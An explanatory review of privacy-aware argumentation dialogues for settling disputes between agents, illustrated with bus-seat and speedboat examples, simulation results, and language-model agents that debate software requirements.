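| Function | Information used | Winner it names |
|---|---|---|
| ω(d(a), d(b)) | both full descriptions | the one who deserves to win |
| ωₚ(r, d(a), α(b, a, g)) | a's role r, a's full description and what b disclosed | the one who deserves to win as far as a can tell |
| φ(α(a, b, g), α(b, a, g)) | only what each side disclosed | the one who actually wins |

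The objective fairness loss is 0 if the actual winner is the deserving one, and 1 otherwise:

l_OL(a, b, g) = 0 if φ(α(a, b, g), α(b, a, g)) = ω(d(a), d(b)), and 1 otherwise.

The subjective fairness loss compares the same outcome with a's own opinion:

l_SL(a, b, r, g) = 0 if φ(α(a, b, g), α(b, a, g)) = ωₚ(r, d(a), α(b, a, g)), and 1 otherwise.

The definitions do not specify what an agent should assume about features the other side has not disclosed, and Cadence's opinion of her defeat depends on that assumption. When she concedes without mentioning her illness, she knows Belle's age but not Belle's health, which leaves four possibilities.

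| Belle's true state | What Cadence assumes | Objective loss | Cadence's subjective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| less ill than Cadence | less ill | 1 | 1 |
| less ill than Cadence | more ill | 1 | 0 |
| more ill than Cadence | less ill | 0 | 1 |
| more ill than Cadence | more ill | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Cadence loses a seat she deserved but thinks the result is fair. In the third, she feels wronged even though the right passenger has the seat. Belle, who has heard nothing about Cadence's health, will probably be content in all four cases. A survey showing that passengers were satisfied would therefore be poor evidence that the right people were getting the seats.

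The corresponding population-wide losses, Ω and Ωₚ, score the state of the system after all pairs have settled their disputes. They must be defined separately for each application.

### Why full disclosure removes both losses

Raymond and colleagues prove that all these losses are zero if every agent discloses everything and three further conditions hold:

- The method of settling disputes is *publicly sound*: given two full descriptions, φ names the same winner as ω.
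- Every agent is *reasonable*: given the other side's full description, its opinion ωₚ is the same as ω.
- The system is *publicly unbiased*: if every pair's dispute ends with the deserving winner, Ω and Ωₚ are both zero.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Both agents disclose everything, so α(a, b, g) = d(a) and α(b, a, g) = d(b). The actual winner is therefore φ(d(a), d(b)).
2. Because the method is publicly sound, φ(d(a), d(b)) = ω(d(a), d(b)). The deserving agent wins, so the objective loss is zero.
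3. Agent a has seen b's full description, so its opinion is ωₚ(r, d(a), d(b)). Because a is reasonable, this equals ω(d(a), d(b)), which is the actual outcome by step 2. The subjective loss is zero.
4. This holds for every pair, so the population losses are zero because the system is publicly unbiased.

The result is nearly true by definition because each condition already contains the conclusion it supports. Soundness means that full information leads to the right winner, and reasonableness means that full information leads to agreement with the right winner. Raymond and colleagues say that the losses "definitionally" converge to zero, and they call the result "a loose bound" because it ignores how dialogues work.

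The theorem still helps trace the source of unfairness. If the method is sound and the agents are reasonable, any unfair outcome between two of them must result from something one of them did not disclose. But reasonableness is a strong condition. A passenger who thinks age should outrank illness is unreasonable in this sense, and even full disclosure would not reconcile her to losing.

The theorem also has little bearing on the dialogue game. It applies only when every agent discloses its full description, which a large budget allows but does not require. In the game, an agent discloses only what it needs for its next reply, and the dialogue ends as soon as one agent has no reply. The theorem does not show that the game is sound either, since Belle lost her reserved seat even with no budget to limit her. However, full disclosure is often unnecessary. Cadence could have won fairly by disclosing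 her illness but not her age.

### Lying and hiding

Verification does not rule out lying. When Belle says that she is 60, Cadence can check that 60 is more than 35, but not that Belle is 60. Raymond and colleagues assume that agents do not lie. Without that assumption, the deductions from the budget would put honest people at a disadvantage, because a patient who reveals a real illness gives up some privacy, while a liar who invents one gives up none, whatever the program deducts.

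Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, worked out when self-interested agents gain nothing by hiding or inventing arguments. In their model, each agent wants one particular argument accepted. Agents submit arguments without penalty, and the outcome is the grounded extension of everything submitted. An agent can gain by hiding an argument. Suppose it holds the first and last arguments in a chain of four, each of which attacks the next, and wants the last one accepted. If everyone submits everything, the first and third arguments are accepted and the agent loses. If it hides the first, the second defeats the third and the agent wins.

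They prove that no agent gains by hiding arguments if no agent's own arguments attack its main claim, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. The proof assumes that an outside verifier catches invented arguments. The expanded cultures of Raymond and colleagues meet the condition on attacks. Every attack in them crosses from one side to the other, so a chain that starts and ends on the same side has an even number of attacks. If Belle and Cadence could give a judge all their arguments without losing privacy, neither would gain by holding back. Their reasons for silence would be privacy and, in the turn-by-turn game, tactics.

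If agents can also lie, the theorem further requires that no argument an agent does not truly hold can defend its claim, even indirectly. Disputes about need fail this condition, because an agent could defend its claim by falsely saying "I am more ill than you" if nobody caught the lie. Honesty in these disputes then depends on some outside check.

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, issues a badge to passengers who have trouble getting a seat, without asking for their medical history or evidence from a doctor. According to TfL's *Please offer me a seat*, holders need not explain their reasons to staff or other passengers, and the badge does not guarantee a seat. TfL has reported issuing more than 44,000 badges. The badge shows only that its holder needs a seat, and other passengers have to take that on trust. If the issuer checked medical evidence, a badge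 could confirm that its holder's illness outranks age without naming the illness. Cadence would then have to disclose the illness to the issuer, but not to other passengers.

### Unequal budgets

Raymond and colleagues define a budget for each agent, but they give both sides the same one in their analysis and leave unequal budgets to future work. Unequal budgets could decide a dispute. Suppose Belle has 14 units and Cadence has 8, with the same costs as before. Belle can say "I may be more ill than you" and disclose that she has a slight cold. Cadence would need 10 units to reply that her own illness is worse, so she has to concede. Belle can win every dispute with Cadence this way, regardless of the facts.

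Equal budgets do not make the parties equal either, because the same kind of disclosure can be much harder for one person than for another. The model can represent this, since it gives each side's copy of an argument its own privacy cost. Cadence might readily mention a sprained ankle but never mention a stigmatised illness. A rule that favours sick people therefore gives the least help to those whose illnesses are hardest to talk about.

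The budget also covers only one dialogue. Someone who argues with a different passenger every morning could stay within it each time and still tell half the regular passengers about her health over a month. Oren and colleagues' method has the same limitation if the agent considers each argument separately, although they point out that revealing a secret now may damage an agent's chances of winning later.

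### What a concession reveals

In the model, an agent uses no units when it keeps a feature private, but a listener who knows the rules can still learn from its silence. In the original dispute, Cadence had enough units to reveal her age, which would have used 4. If she had been older than Belle, she could have said so and maintained her claim. Belle can therefore infer from the concession that Cadence is probably not over 60, although Cadence used no units to disclose this. Belle learns nothing about Cadence's health, because nobody with 8 units can discuss theirs.

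If Belle did not know Cadence's budget, she might learn more. A passenger who starts to answer and then gives up the seat all but reveals that she has a reason she would rather not state. Gao and colleagues' definition of perfect security would count both inferences as leaks, since each leaves Belle less uncertain. Raymond and colleagues' costs cover neither. Later designers have also tried to control disclosure during the argument itself. For example, *PACCART* (2023), an argumentation agent for disputes between users about privacy, chooses which content to share with opposing agents.

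### Whether the loser has an explanation

The transcript of the dispute on a budget contains Cadence's motion and Belle's statement that she may be older and is 60. Under the definition from X-CORE, the explanation is that Cadence asked for the seat but Belle may be older. Both accept rules under which illness outranks age, so this is not a good reason for Belle to have the seat. Raymond and colleagues concede that an agent whose request fails under privacy restrictions receives no justification, so subjective fairness is not guaranteed.

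Cadence knows that she lost because she chose to keep quiet. She cannot know whether she would have won by speaking, because Belle's health never came up. But Belle and anyone who reads the transcript later will conclude that the older passenger was entitled to the seat. In the dispute over the reservation, the transcript was misleading because Belle had argued badly. Here it is misleading even though neither passenger made a mistake.

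A program could correct the account by recording that Cadence conceded because her privacy budget was too low. In this culture, though, her health is the only reason that would have exceeded that budget, so the correction would reveal to Belle roughly what Cadence gave up the seat to hide.

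## What simulated disputes showed about privacy and fairness

How often agents lose the way Cadence did depends on their budgets and on which arguments they choose. Raymond and colleagues studied both effects in two simulations, one with randomly generated rules and one with speedboats.

### Fifty agents and random rules

In each trial of the first simulation, a program generated a culture of 50 arguments. One was the motion, and each of the other 49 compared the two agents on one feature. About 400 attacks connected them, roughly a third of the 1,225 possible pairs. The program numbered the arguments and let each attack only lower-numbered ones, which ruled out loops. It then expanded the culture into hypotheses and verified facts and gave every resulting argument a random privacy cost from 1 to 20. Fifty agents with random features argued in pairs, and each agent took both roles. The simulation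 repeated this for every budget from 0 to 59 and averaged the results over 1,900 trials, each with new agents and a new culture.

Both agents in a dispute used the same one of four strategies to choose among their legal replies.

| Strategy | Reply the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | any legal reply, with equal probability |
| Minimum cost | the one with the lowest privacy cost |
| Offensive | the one that attacks the most arguments |
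| Defensive | the one that the fewest arguments attack |

None of these strategies takes the speaker's own features into account. A 20-year-old might answer a motion with "I may be older than you", because a hypothesis always passes its verifier function.

The defensive strategy gave the lowest subjective and objective losses, and its advantage was clearest at moderate budgets. With almost no budget, agents could hardly argue, and every strategy did badly. With large budgets, the subjective loss fell to zero for all four strategies. This had to happen because the researchers counted a subjective loss only when a dispute ended for lack of budget, so it does not show that the losers would have thought the result fair.

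In a second run of about 10 million dialogues, the agents had no budget limit, and the researchers recorded the privacy lost in each dialogue. The defensive strategy again led to the smallest loss, although it doesn't take privacy loss into account.

Opening with a feature that no other feature outranks works because it ends disputes quickly. When an agent states a hypothesis about such a feature, the adversary's only possible reply is the verified fact that the adversary is ahead on it. The adversary wins if it can give this reply, because the first agent has no answer, and otherwise loses at once. Either way, the agents have disclosed one feature and settled the dispute on a reason that nothing outranks. An agent that starts with a weaker feature lets the dispute move on to stronger ones, and each move discloses more.

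### Why the objective loss never reached zero

The objective loss levelled off above zero under every strategy, even with large budgets. Raymond and colleagues attribute this mainly to their benchmark for the deserving winner. The benchmark uses both agents' full descriptions, removes every false verified fact, and upholds the proponent's motion only if it is sceptically accepted in the preferred extensions. The opponent therefore needs only one surviving attack on the motion to win.

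Suppose that the rules of the bus count age and length of journey, and that neither outranks the other. Belle is 60 and travelling three stops. Cadence is 35 and travelling ten. If Cadence asks for the seat, the benchmark works as follows:

1. Two verified facts are true, that Belle is older and that Cadence is travelling farther. Nothing attacks either of them.
2. Belle's age defeats Cadence's hypothesis that she may be older than Belle.
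3. That leaves nothing to defeat Belle's hypothesis that she may be older, which attacks Cadence's motion.
4. The motion fails, so Belle should keep the seat.

If Belle asks instead, the length of Cadence's journey defeats Belle's motion in the same way, and Cadence should keep the seat. The benchmark always favours the passenger who did not ask. This makes sense if that passenger is already sitting there, since the one asking then has to justify a change, but the preference is arbitrary if both passengers reach an empty seat together.

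The dialogue may not reproduce even this result. If Belle replies to Cadence's motion by saying that she may be travelling farther, Cadence can refute her, and Belle cannot go back and argue from her age instead.

To score the outcomes, the researchers drew a precedence graph for the benchmark and one for each strategy, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first wins in both roles. They then compared each strategy's graph with the benchmark graph, one pair of agents at a time. A pair adds 1 to the loss if the graphs rank the two agents in opposite orders, 2/3 if only one graph ranks them, and 1/3 if neither does. The benchmark graph has no arrow between Belle and Cadence, so the loss for that pair depends on what each says as the opponent.

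| Belle's reply as opponent | Cadence's reply as opponent | Winner of the two disputes | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | journey | the opponent, both times | 1/3 |
| age | age | Belle, both times | 2/3 |
| journey | journey | Cadence, both times | 2/3 |
| journey | age | the proponent, both times | 1/3 |

In the first row, both disputes match the benchmark, but the pair still adds 1/3, so the loss could not reach zero unless the benchmark ranked every pair. In the last row, both disputes contradict the benchmark, but the pair scores the same as a perfect match. The measure can still help compare strategies on the same cultures, but its absolute value is a poor guide to how many agents lost unfairly.

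Such pairs are probably common in the simulation. If the attacks were spread evenly, a culture of this size would have about three features that no other feature outranks, and two agents with random features would often each be ahead on a different one.

### Sixteen speedboats

In the second simulation, eight speedboats started at each end of a stretch of open water 20 km long and 2 km wide, and headed for the opposite end. All of them started and finished within 200 metres of the centre line, so the two groups met in the middle. The boats drove at their top speed of 30 metres per second whenever they could.

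Each of the thirteen properties ranked in the boats' culture as reasons for priority had a privacy cost. The cost was 0 for disclosing the boat's category, from civilian to military, and 20 for disclosing an undercover agent on board. Raymond and colleagues treated these costs as delays, assuming that a crew needs longer to get clearance for more sensitive information.

Two boats begin a dispute when they come within 1,000 metres of each other. The loser starts to steer away at a distance of

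r = 1,000 − (z / 2g) × (1,000 − 100),

where z is the total privacy cost of what both boats disclosed and g is each boat's budget. In the main tests g was 30. A dispute that cost 16 would make the loser turn at 760 metres, and one that cost 44 would make it turn at 340 metres. Two boats approaching head-on at full speed cover those distances in about 13 and 6 seconds. If they come within 100 metres, the winner has to turn away too.

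The researchers ran 100 trials for each strategy. They measured how rough the ride was by the boats' sideways acceleration, how abruptly that acceleration changed, and how fast the boats turned. The offensive and defensive strategies gave significantly smoother rides than the other two on all three measures.

To measure fairness, they compared three paths for each boat:

- The nominal path is the one the boat took.
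- The subjective path is the one it would have taken if it had refused to give way whenever it lost for lack of budget.
- The objective path is the one it would have taken if all boats had known everything about each other at no cost and followed the benchmark.

The distance between two paths was the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog walk along one and its owner along the other, with neither turning back. Objective unfairness is the distance between the nominal and objective paths, and subjective unfairness is the distance between the nominal and subjective paths. The distance between the subjective and objective paths is the "subjectivity gap", which measures how far a boat's own view of the right outcome is from the benchmark's. (The 2021 preprint prints the formula for subjective unfairness again in place of this one, but its text and the journal version give the definition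 used here.)

The offensive and defensive strategies did about equally well and almost eliminated subjective unfairness. Minimum cost did worst on all the measures, behind even random choice. This does not fit the claim in the paper's discussion that any informed strategy beats random choice. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat the 1,600 boats for each strategy as independent observations, although boats in the same trial kept forcing each other off course.

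### Why the cheapest arguments cost the most

An argument's privacy cost was unrelated to its strength in the random cultures, but in the boat culture stronger arguments tended to have higher costs. A boat that always chose the reply with the lowest cost therefore tended to choose a weak one, which the other boat could answer.

Suppose that boats A and B are alike in every property, so neither can state a verified fact that it is ahead. Both use the minimum-cost strategy, and A asks for right of way. The published costs and attacks then give this dispute:

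| Move | What the boat discloses | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the motion | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B: "My category may be higher." | category | 0 | 0 |
| A: "My task status may be higher." | whether it is on a task | 3 | 3 |
| B: "My task may be more important." | nature of the task | 7 | 10 |
| A: "My crew may have a higher military rank." | military rank | 8 | 18 |
| B: "My emergency may be more serious." | any emergency on board | 10 | 28 |
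| A: "My passenger may be more important." | any prime minister or head of state on board | 16 | 44 |

B has no reply, so A wins and B starts to turn at 340 metres. The two boats have disclosed six properties. Under the defensive strategy, B would have answered the motion by disclosing whether it had a prime minister or head of state on board, at a privacy cost of 16. The dispute would have ended there, with A turning at 760 metres.

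The minimum-cost strategy reveals a little less on each move but makes the dispute longer, and the more sensitive argument comes up anyway. Disputes between people are probably more like the boat culture than the random ones. A bus passenger who mentions her age first to protect her privacy may end up disclosing her illness as well.

### One reason that decides every dispute

The boat results are weaker evidence about fairness than they seem. Having a prime minister or head of state on board is the top-ranked reason, so it attacks the most arguments and has the fewest attackers. Under the published definitions, a boat using either the offensive or the defensive strategy therefore answers every motion with the same hypothesis, that its passenger may be more important, and never discusses the other twelve properties. This would explain why the two strategies did about equally well.

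If one boat is carrying a more important passenger, it wins, as it should. But often neither boat has an important passenger. The opponent then says that its passenger may be more important, while disclosing that it has no important passenger. The proponent cannot truthfully say that its own passenger is more important, and no other reason outranks this one, so the proponent gives way.

The benchmark gives the same result. Neither boat has a verified fact to settle the question, so their hypotheses about passengers attack each other. Some preferred extensions contain the opponent's hypothesis, which defeats the motion, so the motion is not sceptically accepted. This holds whatever the boats' other properties are, so a boat that is on fire and asks for priority loses even to one that is not on fire.

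If the simulator handles ties as the published definitions do, which it may not, the offensive and defensive strategies matched the benchmark closely because both depend only on one property and a rule that ties go to the opponent. The finding of smoother rides is not in doubt, since a dispute that ends sooner gives the loser more time to turn. A simple fix would be to bar an agent from stating a hypothesis about a property it lacks. A more general one would be to move on to the next feature when agents are equal on the current one.

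### What the simulations left out

The assumption by Raymond and colleagues that agents are honest matters particularly here. A dishonest boat could use the strategies that work best among honest boats to work out which lie to tell, which is that it has a head of state on board.

Every agent in a trial used the same strategy, so the simulations do not show how a defensive agent would perform against a minimum-cost one or whether an agent would gain by switching strategies. The researchers suggest studying populations whose members use different strategies and letting agents return to earlier moves.

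The disputes were also all between two agents, although a boat may have to avoid several others at once. The researchers acknowledge that one boat's decision can affect many more. *ArgRE*, a later work on requirements that compete for limited computing power, energy or response time, also settles conflicts in pairs by default, partly because this makes them easier to interpret. It has an optional extra step for conflicts that form a loop across several pairs.

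Finally, the experiments involved no people. They measured subjective unfairness as the number of exhausted budgets or the distance between simulated paths. A person on the losing boat might be content to give way to avoid a collision, or might resent losing because of a hypothesis about a passenger who did not exist.

### Agents with different attitudes to privacy

*PACCART* tested agents with different strategies against each other. Its agents argue for users who disagree about sharing something they own jointly, such as a group photo. Three settings control how much an agent reveals:

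- *Scope* is how much it says at each turn. It can give its shortest argument, its longest, a random one, or all the useful ones at once.
- *Division* is how finely it sorts its information into levels, from the least to the most sensitive. It uses up one level before moving to the next.
- *Dedication* is the probability that it moves to the next level instead of giving up. With four levels and a dedication of 75 per cent, the agent has a 42 per cent chance of reaching the most sensitive one.

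The settings combine into 80 types of agent. The researchers matched every type with every other in 200 generated disputes, a total of 1,280,000, and had each agent argue both sides.

Agents that said less at each turn concealed more and also won more often, probably because a longer argument gives the other side more points to attack. Agents with finer divisions or less dedication also concealed more, but they won less often. Agents that never moved beyond their first level won far less often than those with a dedication of 25 per cent, and concealed only a little more.

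In a second test, the researchers matched agents to five types of user, from people who know and care a lot about privacy to those who do neither, and had them argue against a population with a realistic mix of types. An agent that revealed everything useful at once won only 18.5 per cent of its disputes. The agents for the most privacy-conscious users won least often and concealed the most, while those for the least concerned users won most often and concealed the least. The researchers call this equitable because the average of the scores for winning and concealment was similar for all five types. But that average gives winning and privacy equal weight, which users may not accept.

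They also surveyed 105 people about how much they would trust such an agent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The basic version, with none of the settings above, scored 2.86 at first. A version with all the additions, including control over disclosure and explanations of the agent's actions, scored 3.47. When participants then rated the basic version again, it scored 2.36. The participants had only read descriptions of the agent, and seeing the additions one by one may have encouraged them to rate the full version higher. None had lost a dispute, so the survey does not show whether a loser would accept the result.

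### Agents that learn from explanations

Raymond's 2022 thesis also studied agents that learn their behaviour instead of following a fixed strategy. It built on a single-agent method from *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments* (Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok, 2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Many such agents train on samples from a memory of past experiences. Prioritised replay, a common approach, favours the experiences that the agent predicted worst. When there are many rules and exceptions, however, it may not give the agent enough examples of the rare exceptions.

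Sovrano and colleagues sorted the agent's memory into groups by the explanation for each reward. In a football game, one group might contain experiences of goals, another of offsides and another of fouls. An experience with several explanations goes into the smallest group. The program then samples a group and an experience within it, favoring those from which the agent still has most to learn.

They tested this on nine learning tasks in simulated driving environments, whose rulebooks were cultures of varying complexity. Agents with sorted memories consistently did better than those using prioritised replay, and sometimes learned a task that the others failed to learn. The agent does not need to understand the explanations. The researchers compare it to Luke in *Star Wars* learning to fly from Chewbacca, whose language he doesn't speak, by associating different growls with different mistakes.

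*Explanations for Autonomous Agents* extends the idea to several learning agents that each observe only part of their surroundings. Agents that exchanged explanations developed more effective and robust collective behaviour. Unlike those on the bus, these explanations help agents learn and do not have to justify a decision to the loser of a dispute. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) similarly adds communication between agents to a method for explaining what reinforcement-learning agents do. It reports more stable learning and explanations that match the agents' behaviour more closely, but leaves human-readable reasons to future work.

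## Private argument graphs and arguing language models, 2023 to 2026

Agents with a shared culture agree on which reasons defeat which, even if they disagree about facts. Many disputants lack this agreement. Belle may think that age matters more than a bad knee while Cadence thinks the opposite, and each may know of reasons the other has never considered. Researchers have tried two ways of arguing without a shared rule graph. In one, agents keep private graphs with numerical weights and reveal parts of them. In the other, language models argue in ordinary prose while a program builds a graph from what they write.

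### Revealing a private graph piece by piece

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, designed a dialogue for a person who disagrees with a machine's output, such as a film recommendation. The same rules would work for any dispute over a single claim. They extend Dung's framework by letting arguments support other arguments as well as attack them, and by giving every argument a base score, which is how strong an agent finds it before considering any others. The extended framework is a quadruple (X, A, S, τ) of the arguments, the attacks, the supports and the function that assigns base scores.

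Each agent has a private graph of this kind, a scale of scores, and a method for calculating an argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. The scale has negative, neutral and positive parts, and an agent's stance on a claim is the part that contains the claim's final strength. Rago and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, on which strengths below 0.5 are negative and strengths above 0.5 are positive.

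An argumentative exchange about a claim e has three components:

- a series of public graphs B₀, …, Bₙ, in which B₀ contains only e and each later graph contains the one before it
- the private graph, scale and method of each agent at every step
- a record of which agent contributed each attack or support, and when

When an attack or support appears in the public graph, the other agents add it to their private graphs, along with any argument that is new to them. Each agent chooses its own base score for a new argument. Agents cannot withdraw contributions. They can see each other's stances on e but not each other's scores. The exchange succeeds once all the stances match, and fails if the agents give up first.

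Two agents who know the same two arguments must still agree on whether one attacks or supports the other, though they may disagree about how much the attack or support matters. Rago and colleagues also assume that the agents are truthful, and they exclude loops, so two arguments such as Cadence's knee and Belle's back cannot attack each other.

### Six arguments about a seat

The paper's worked example has a machine, a person and six arguments labelled only with letters. The arguments' content can come from the dispute over the seat, with Belle in the machine's role and Cadence in the person's.

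| Argument | Role | Belle's base score | Cadence's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: Cadence should have the seat | the claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| a: Belle is older | attacks e | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b: Cadence has a bad knee | supports e | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c: Belle had a fall last week | supports a | 0.6 | not known to her |
| d: Belle has just run for the bus | attacks a | not known to her | 0.6 |
| f: Cadence had knee surgery last month | supports b | not known to her | 0.5 |

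Let τ be an argument's base score, v⁻ the combined strength of its attackers and v⁺ that of its supporters. Its final strength is

τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺, and τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) otherwise.

Two attackers with strengths v₁ and v₂ combine to v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, and so do two supporters.

For Belle, the fall raises the strength of the age argument to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The claim's strength is then 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.336, so she opposes it. For Cadence, the run for the bus lowers the strength of the age argument to 0.32, and the surgery raises the strength of the knee argument to 0.6. The claim's strength is then 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.32) = 0.712, so she supports it.

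They begin by stating a and b, which both already know. Belle then mentions her fall. Cadence gives this a base score of only 0.2, so her strength for the claim drops only to 0.648. With the maximum score of 1, it would have dropped to 0.432, and Cadence would have agreed that she should not have the seat.

Cadence can now reply with d or f. Her stronger argument is d, the run for the bus. If Belle accepts it at Cadence's own score of 0.6, Belle's strength for the claim rises to 0.42, which is not enough for her to agree. If Cadence instead mentions f, the surgery, and Belle accepts it at 0.5, the strength rises to 0.546 and Belle agrees to the claim. Cadence could have found the better reply without seeing Belle's scores. Applying her own scores to the public graph, she would expect the surgery to raise the claim's strength by 0.24 and the run to raise it by 0.216.

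The news of the surgery will change Belle's mind if she gives it a base score above about 0.39, but not otherwise. No rule requires her to score it that high, and if she wants the seat, she has a reason to score it lower. Under a shared culture, she would have to give way when she ran out of replies. Here she can keep disagreeing, in which case something other than the exchange must decide who gets the seat.

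Rago and colleagues prove that the final stances depend only on the contents of the last public graph, not on who contributed each argument or in which order. This presumably requires each agent to give a new argument the same score whenever it arrives. Belle could then no longer lose a seat merely by mentioning her age before her reservation, as she could in the games that allow one reply per move. They also prove that, under the formula above, whenever an agent's stance on the claim rises, the public graph contains an argument in the claim's favour. This explains little about why the stance rose. The graph for the seat contains the knee, the surgery, Belle's age and her fall, but a bystander cannot see that the surgery persuaded Belle, because that depends on her private scores.

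### Most simulated exchanges failed

Rago and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated graphs. For each test, they drew a graph of 15 arguments for each agent from a common pool of 30 and assigned the arguments random base scores, repeating this until the agents disagreed. Both agents were simulated, one as the machine and the other as a person. The researchers ran 1,000 exchanges for each combination of behaviours. In the results below, the simulated person marked down every new argument by 0.2, to imitate people's tendency to discount evidence against their views.

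| How the machine argued | Base score it gave new arguments | Exchanges that ended in agreement | Share of those in which the machine's view prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four direct arguments at once, with no reply from the person | – | 8.6% | 100% |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Its strongest argument each turn | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
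| The argument with the largest expected effect each turn | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

The first row resembles an ordinary explanation, which a program gives once and does not discuss. Turn-taking worked better, partly because the agents said more. When the researchers limited the turn-taking machine to three arguments, it reached agreement in 9.8 per cent of exchanges, not significantly more than 8.6 per cent.

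Choosing arguments by expected effect instead of strength raised the rate of agreement from 42.2 to 48.4 per cent, which fits the seat example. The weight the machine gave to what it heard mattered more. As that weight increased, the two sides agreed more often and the machine's own view won less often. This suits a program meant to find out whether it has made a mistake, but two agents competing for a seat would each prefer the other to give more weight to what it hears.

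### Claims that stay credible

The strength of Cadence's claim rises and falls during the exchange. Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, proposed ways to describe such changes, using terms borrowed mostly from the study of concurrent computer programs. They treat a dialogue as a sequence of weighted graphs G₁, …, Gₙ. They choose a set T of topic arguments, which appear in all the graphs, and a threshold t above which an argument counts as credible.

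| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Safety | Every argument in T has a strength of at least t in every graph. |
| Liveness | Every argument in T has a strength of at least t in the last graph. |
| Oscillation | Every argument in T crosses t at least once. |
| Ideal fairness | If any argument in T is safe, all of them are. |
| Live fairness | If any argument in T is live, all of them are. |
| Cautious fairness | If any argument in T is safe, all of them are live. |

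With a threshold of 0.5, Cadence's claim is safe by her own scores, which fall from 0.712 to 0.648. By Belle's scores it is live but not safe, because it stays at 0.336 until the surgery comes up and then rises to 0.546. A safe claim is also live and never oscillates.

The fairness conditions suit topics that can all succeed together. Suppose T contains both Belle's and Cadence's claims to the seat. A dialogue that keeps Cadence's claim above the threshold and Belle's below it throughout fails all three conditions, even if Cadence deserves the seat. A dialogue in which neither claim ever becomes credible passes all three, because the conditions apply only when some argument succeeds. This kind of fairness therefore has little to do with the objective and subjective unfairness that Raymond and colleagues measured.

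Ganguly and colleagues also give two scores for how evenly credibility is spread, one based on Shannon entropy and one on the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. In their example with three graphs, two arguments reach the threshold in two graphs each and a third reaches it in all three. The entropy score is 0.98, where 1 means perfectly equal, and the Gini score is 0.46, where 0 means perfectly equal. If the same pattern occurred in a dialogue twice as long, the entropy score would not change but the Gini score would rise to 0.76, so the Gini score cannot be used to compare dialogues of different lengths.

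A designer may want to guarantee in advance that, for example, a well-founded claim will stay safe. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a claim credible at the end was credible throughout if no new argument ever attacks or supports an existing one and the strength of an argument depends only on what leads to it. The first condition rules out replies to earlier arguments, which are a normal part of a dispute.

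General guarantees are hard because strengthening a single argument can push a claim first one way and then the other. Ganguly and colleagues show this with a graph in which one argument reaches two topics by several routes. The same thing happens in a smaller graph. Suppose Cadence's claim has a base score of 0.5 and is supported by her recent operation, which has strength x. The operation also supports two objections, that the free wheelchair space would suit her better and that she is getting off at the clinic at the next stop. Neither objection has any weight without the operation, so each has strength x. Together they have strength 2x − x², which exceeds the operation's direct support by x − x². The claim's strength is therefore 0.5 − 0.5(x − x²), which falls until x = 0.5 and then rises.

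| Strength of the operation, x | Strength of Cadence's claim |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the claim goes from credible to not credible and back again, even though the evidence for the operation only gets stronger. To predict this, a designer would need to know every route through the graph, but in a private exchange neither side knows the other's whole graph.

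### Language models that argue over a time limit

All these methods need somebody to write the arguments in a formal notation, but language models can extract them from ordinary text. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) recommend having a language model propose arguments and attacks, and a conventional solver compute which arguments stand. Anyone who disagrees can then edit the graph. In their medical example, a physician adds that a patient has a condition that rules out the recommended drug, and the solver recalculates the recommendation.

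*ArgRE* applies this division to the requirements for new software, which compete for resources such as processing time and energy. It works as follows:

1. Five agents, all running the language model GPT-4o mini, read the same project description. They speak respectively for safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, and legal and ethical responsibility. Each proposes requirements without seeing the others' proposals.
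2. A coordinating program compares the proposals pair by pair and flags those with very similar wording. A language model labels each flagged pair as redundant, as competing for a limited resource or as logically incompatible.
3. The agents debate each conflict for up to three rounds of proposals, critiques and refinements.
4. A language model converts the record of the debate into a list of arguments, and the program adds the attacks. A critique attacks the proposal it rejects. A refinement attacks the proposal it replaces and the critique it answers.
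5. A solver computes the grounded or the preferred extension. If there are several preferred extensions, it can keep what they have in common or choose the one that best fits the project's priorities.

The second step can miss conflicts, because two requirements may compete for the same processor while having few words in common.

In one project, the agents designed the software that a self-driving car uses to combine data from its sensors. The safety agent asked for up to 500 milliseconds so that the car could check the data twice. The efficiency agent replied that the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds, so the result had to be ready within that time. The program flagged this as a conflict over a limited resource. After three rounds, the agents agreed on a quick check within 30 milliseconds, a thorough background check of up to 500 milliseconds, and a fallback.

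The debate contains six arguments:

- a₁: the safety agent proposes 500 milliseconds.
- a₂: the efficiency agent objects that the limit is 30.
- a₃: the safety agent suggests a quick check and a thorough one.
- a₄: the efficiency agent objects that the thorough check must not hold up the car's planning.
- a₅: the safety agent proposes the final design.
- a₆: the efficiency agent accepts it.

Critiques attack proposals, so a₂ attacks a₁ and a₄ attacks a₃. Refinements attack the proposals they replace and the critiques they answer, so a₃ attacks a₁ and a₂, and a₅ attacks a₃ and a₄. Finally, a₆ attacks a₂ because accepting the design resolves the original objection.

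Nothing attacks a₅ or a₆, so both are accepted, and they defeat a₂, a₃ and a₄. Since a₂ and a₃ were the only attackers of a₁, the original proposal of 500 milliseconds, a₁ is reinstated and the grounded extension is {a₁, a₅, a₆}. The diagram marks only a₅ and a₆ as accepted. According to the text, a₁ remains as a record of the original intention, and a later step merges it with the final design.

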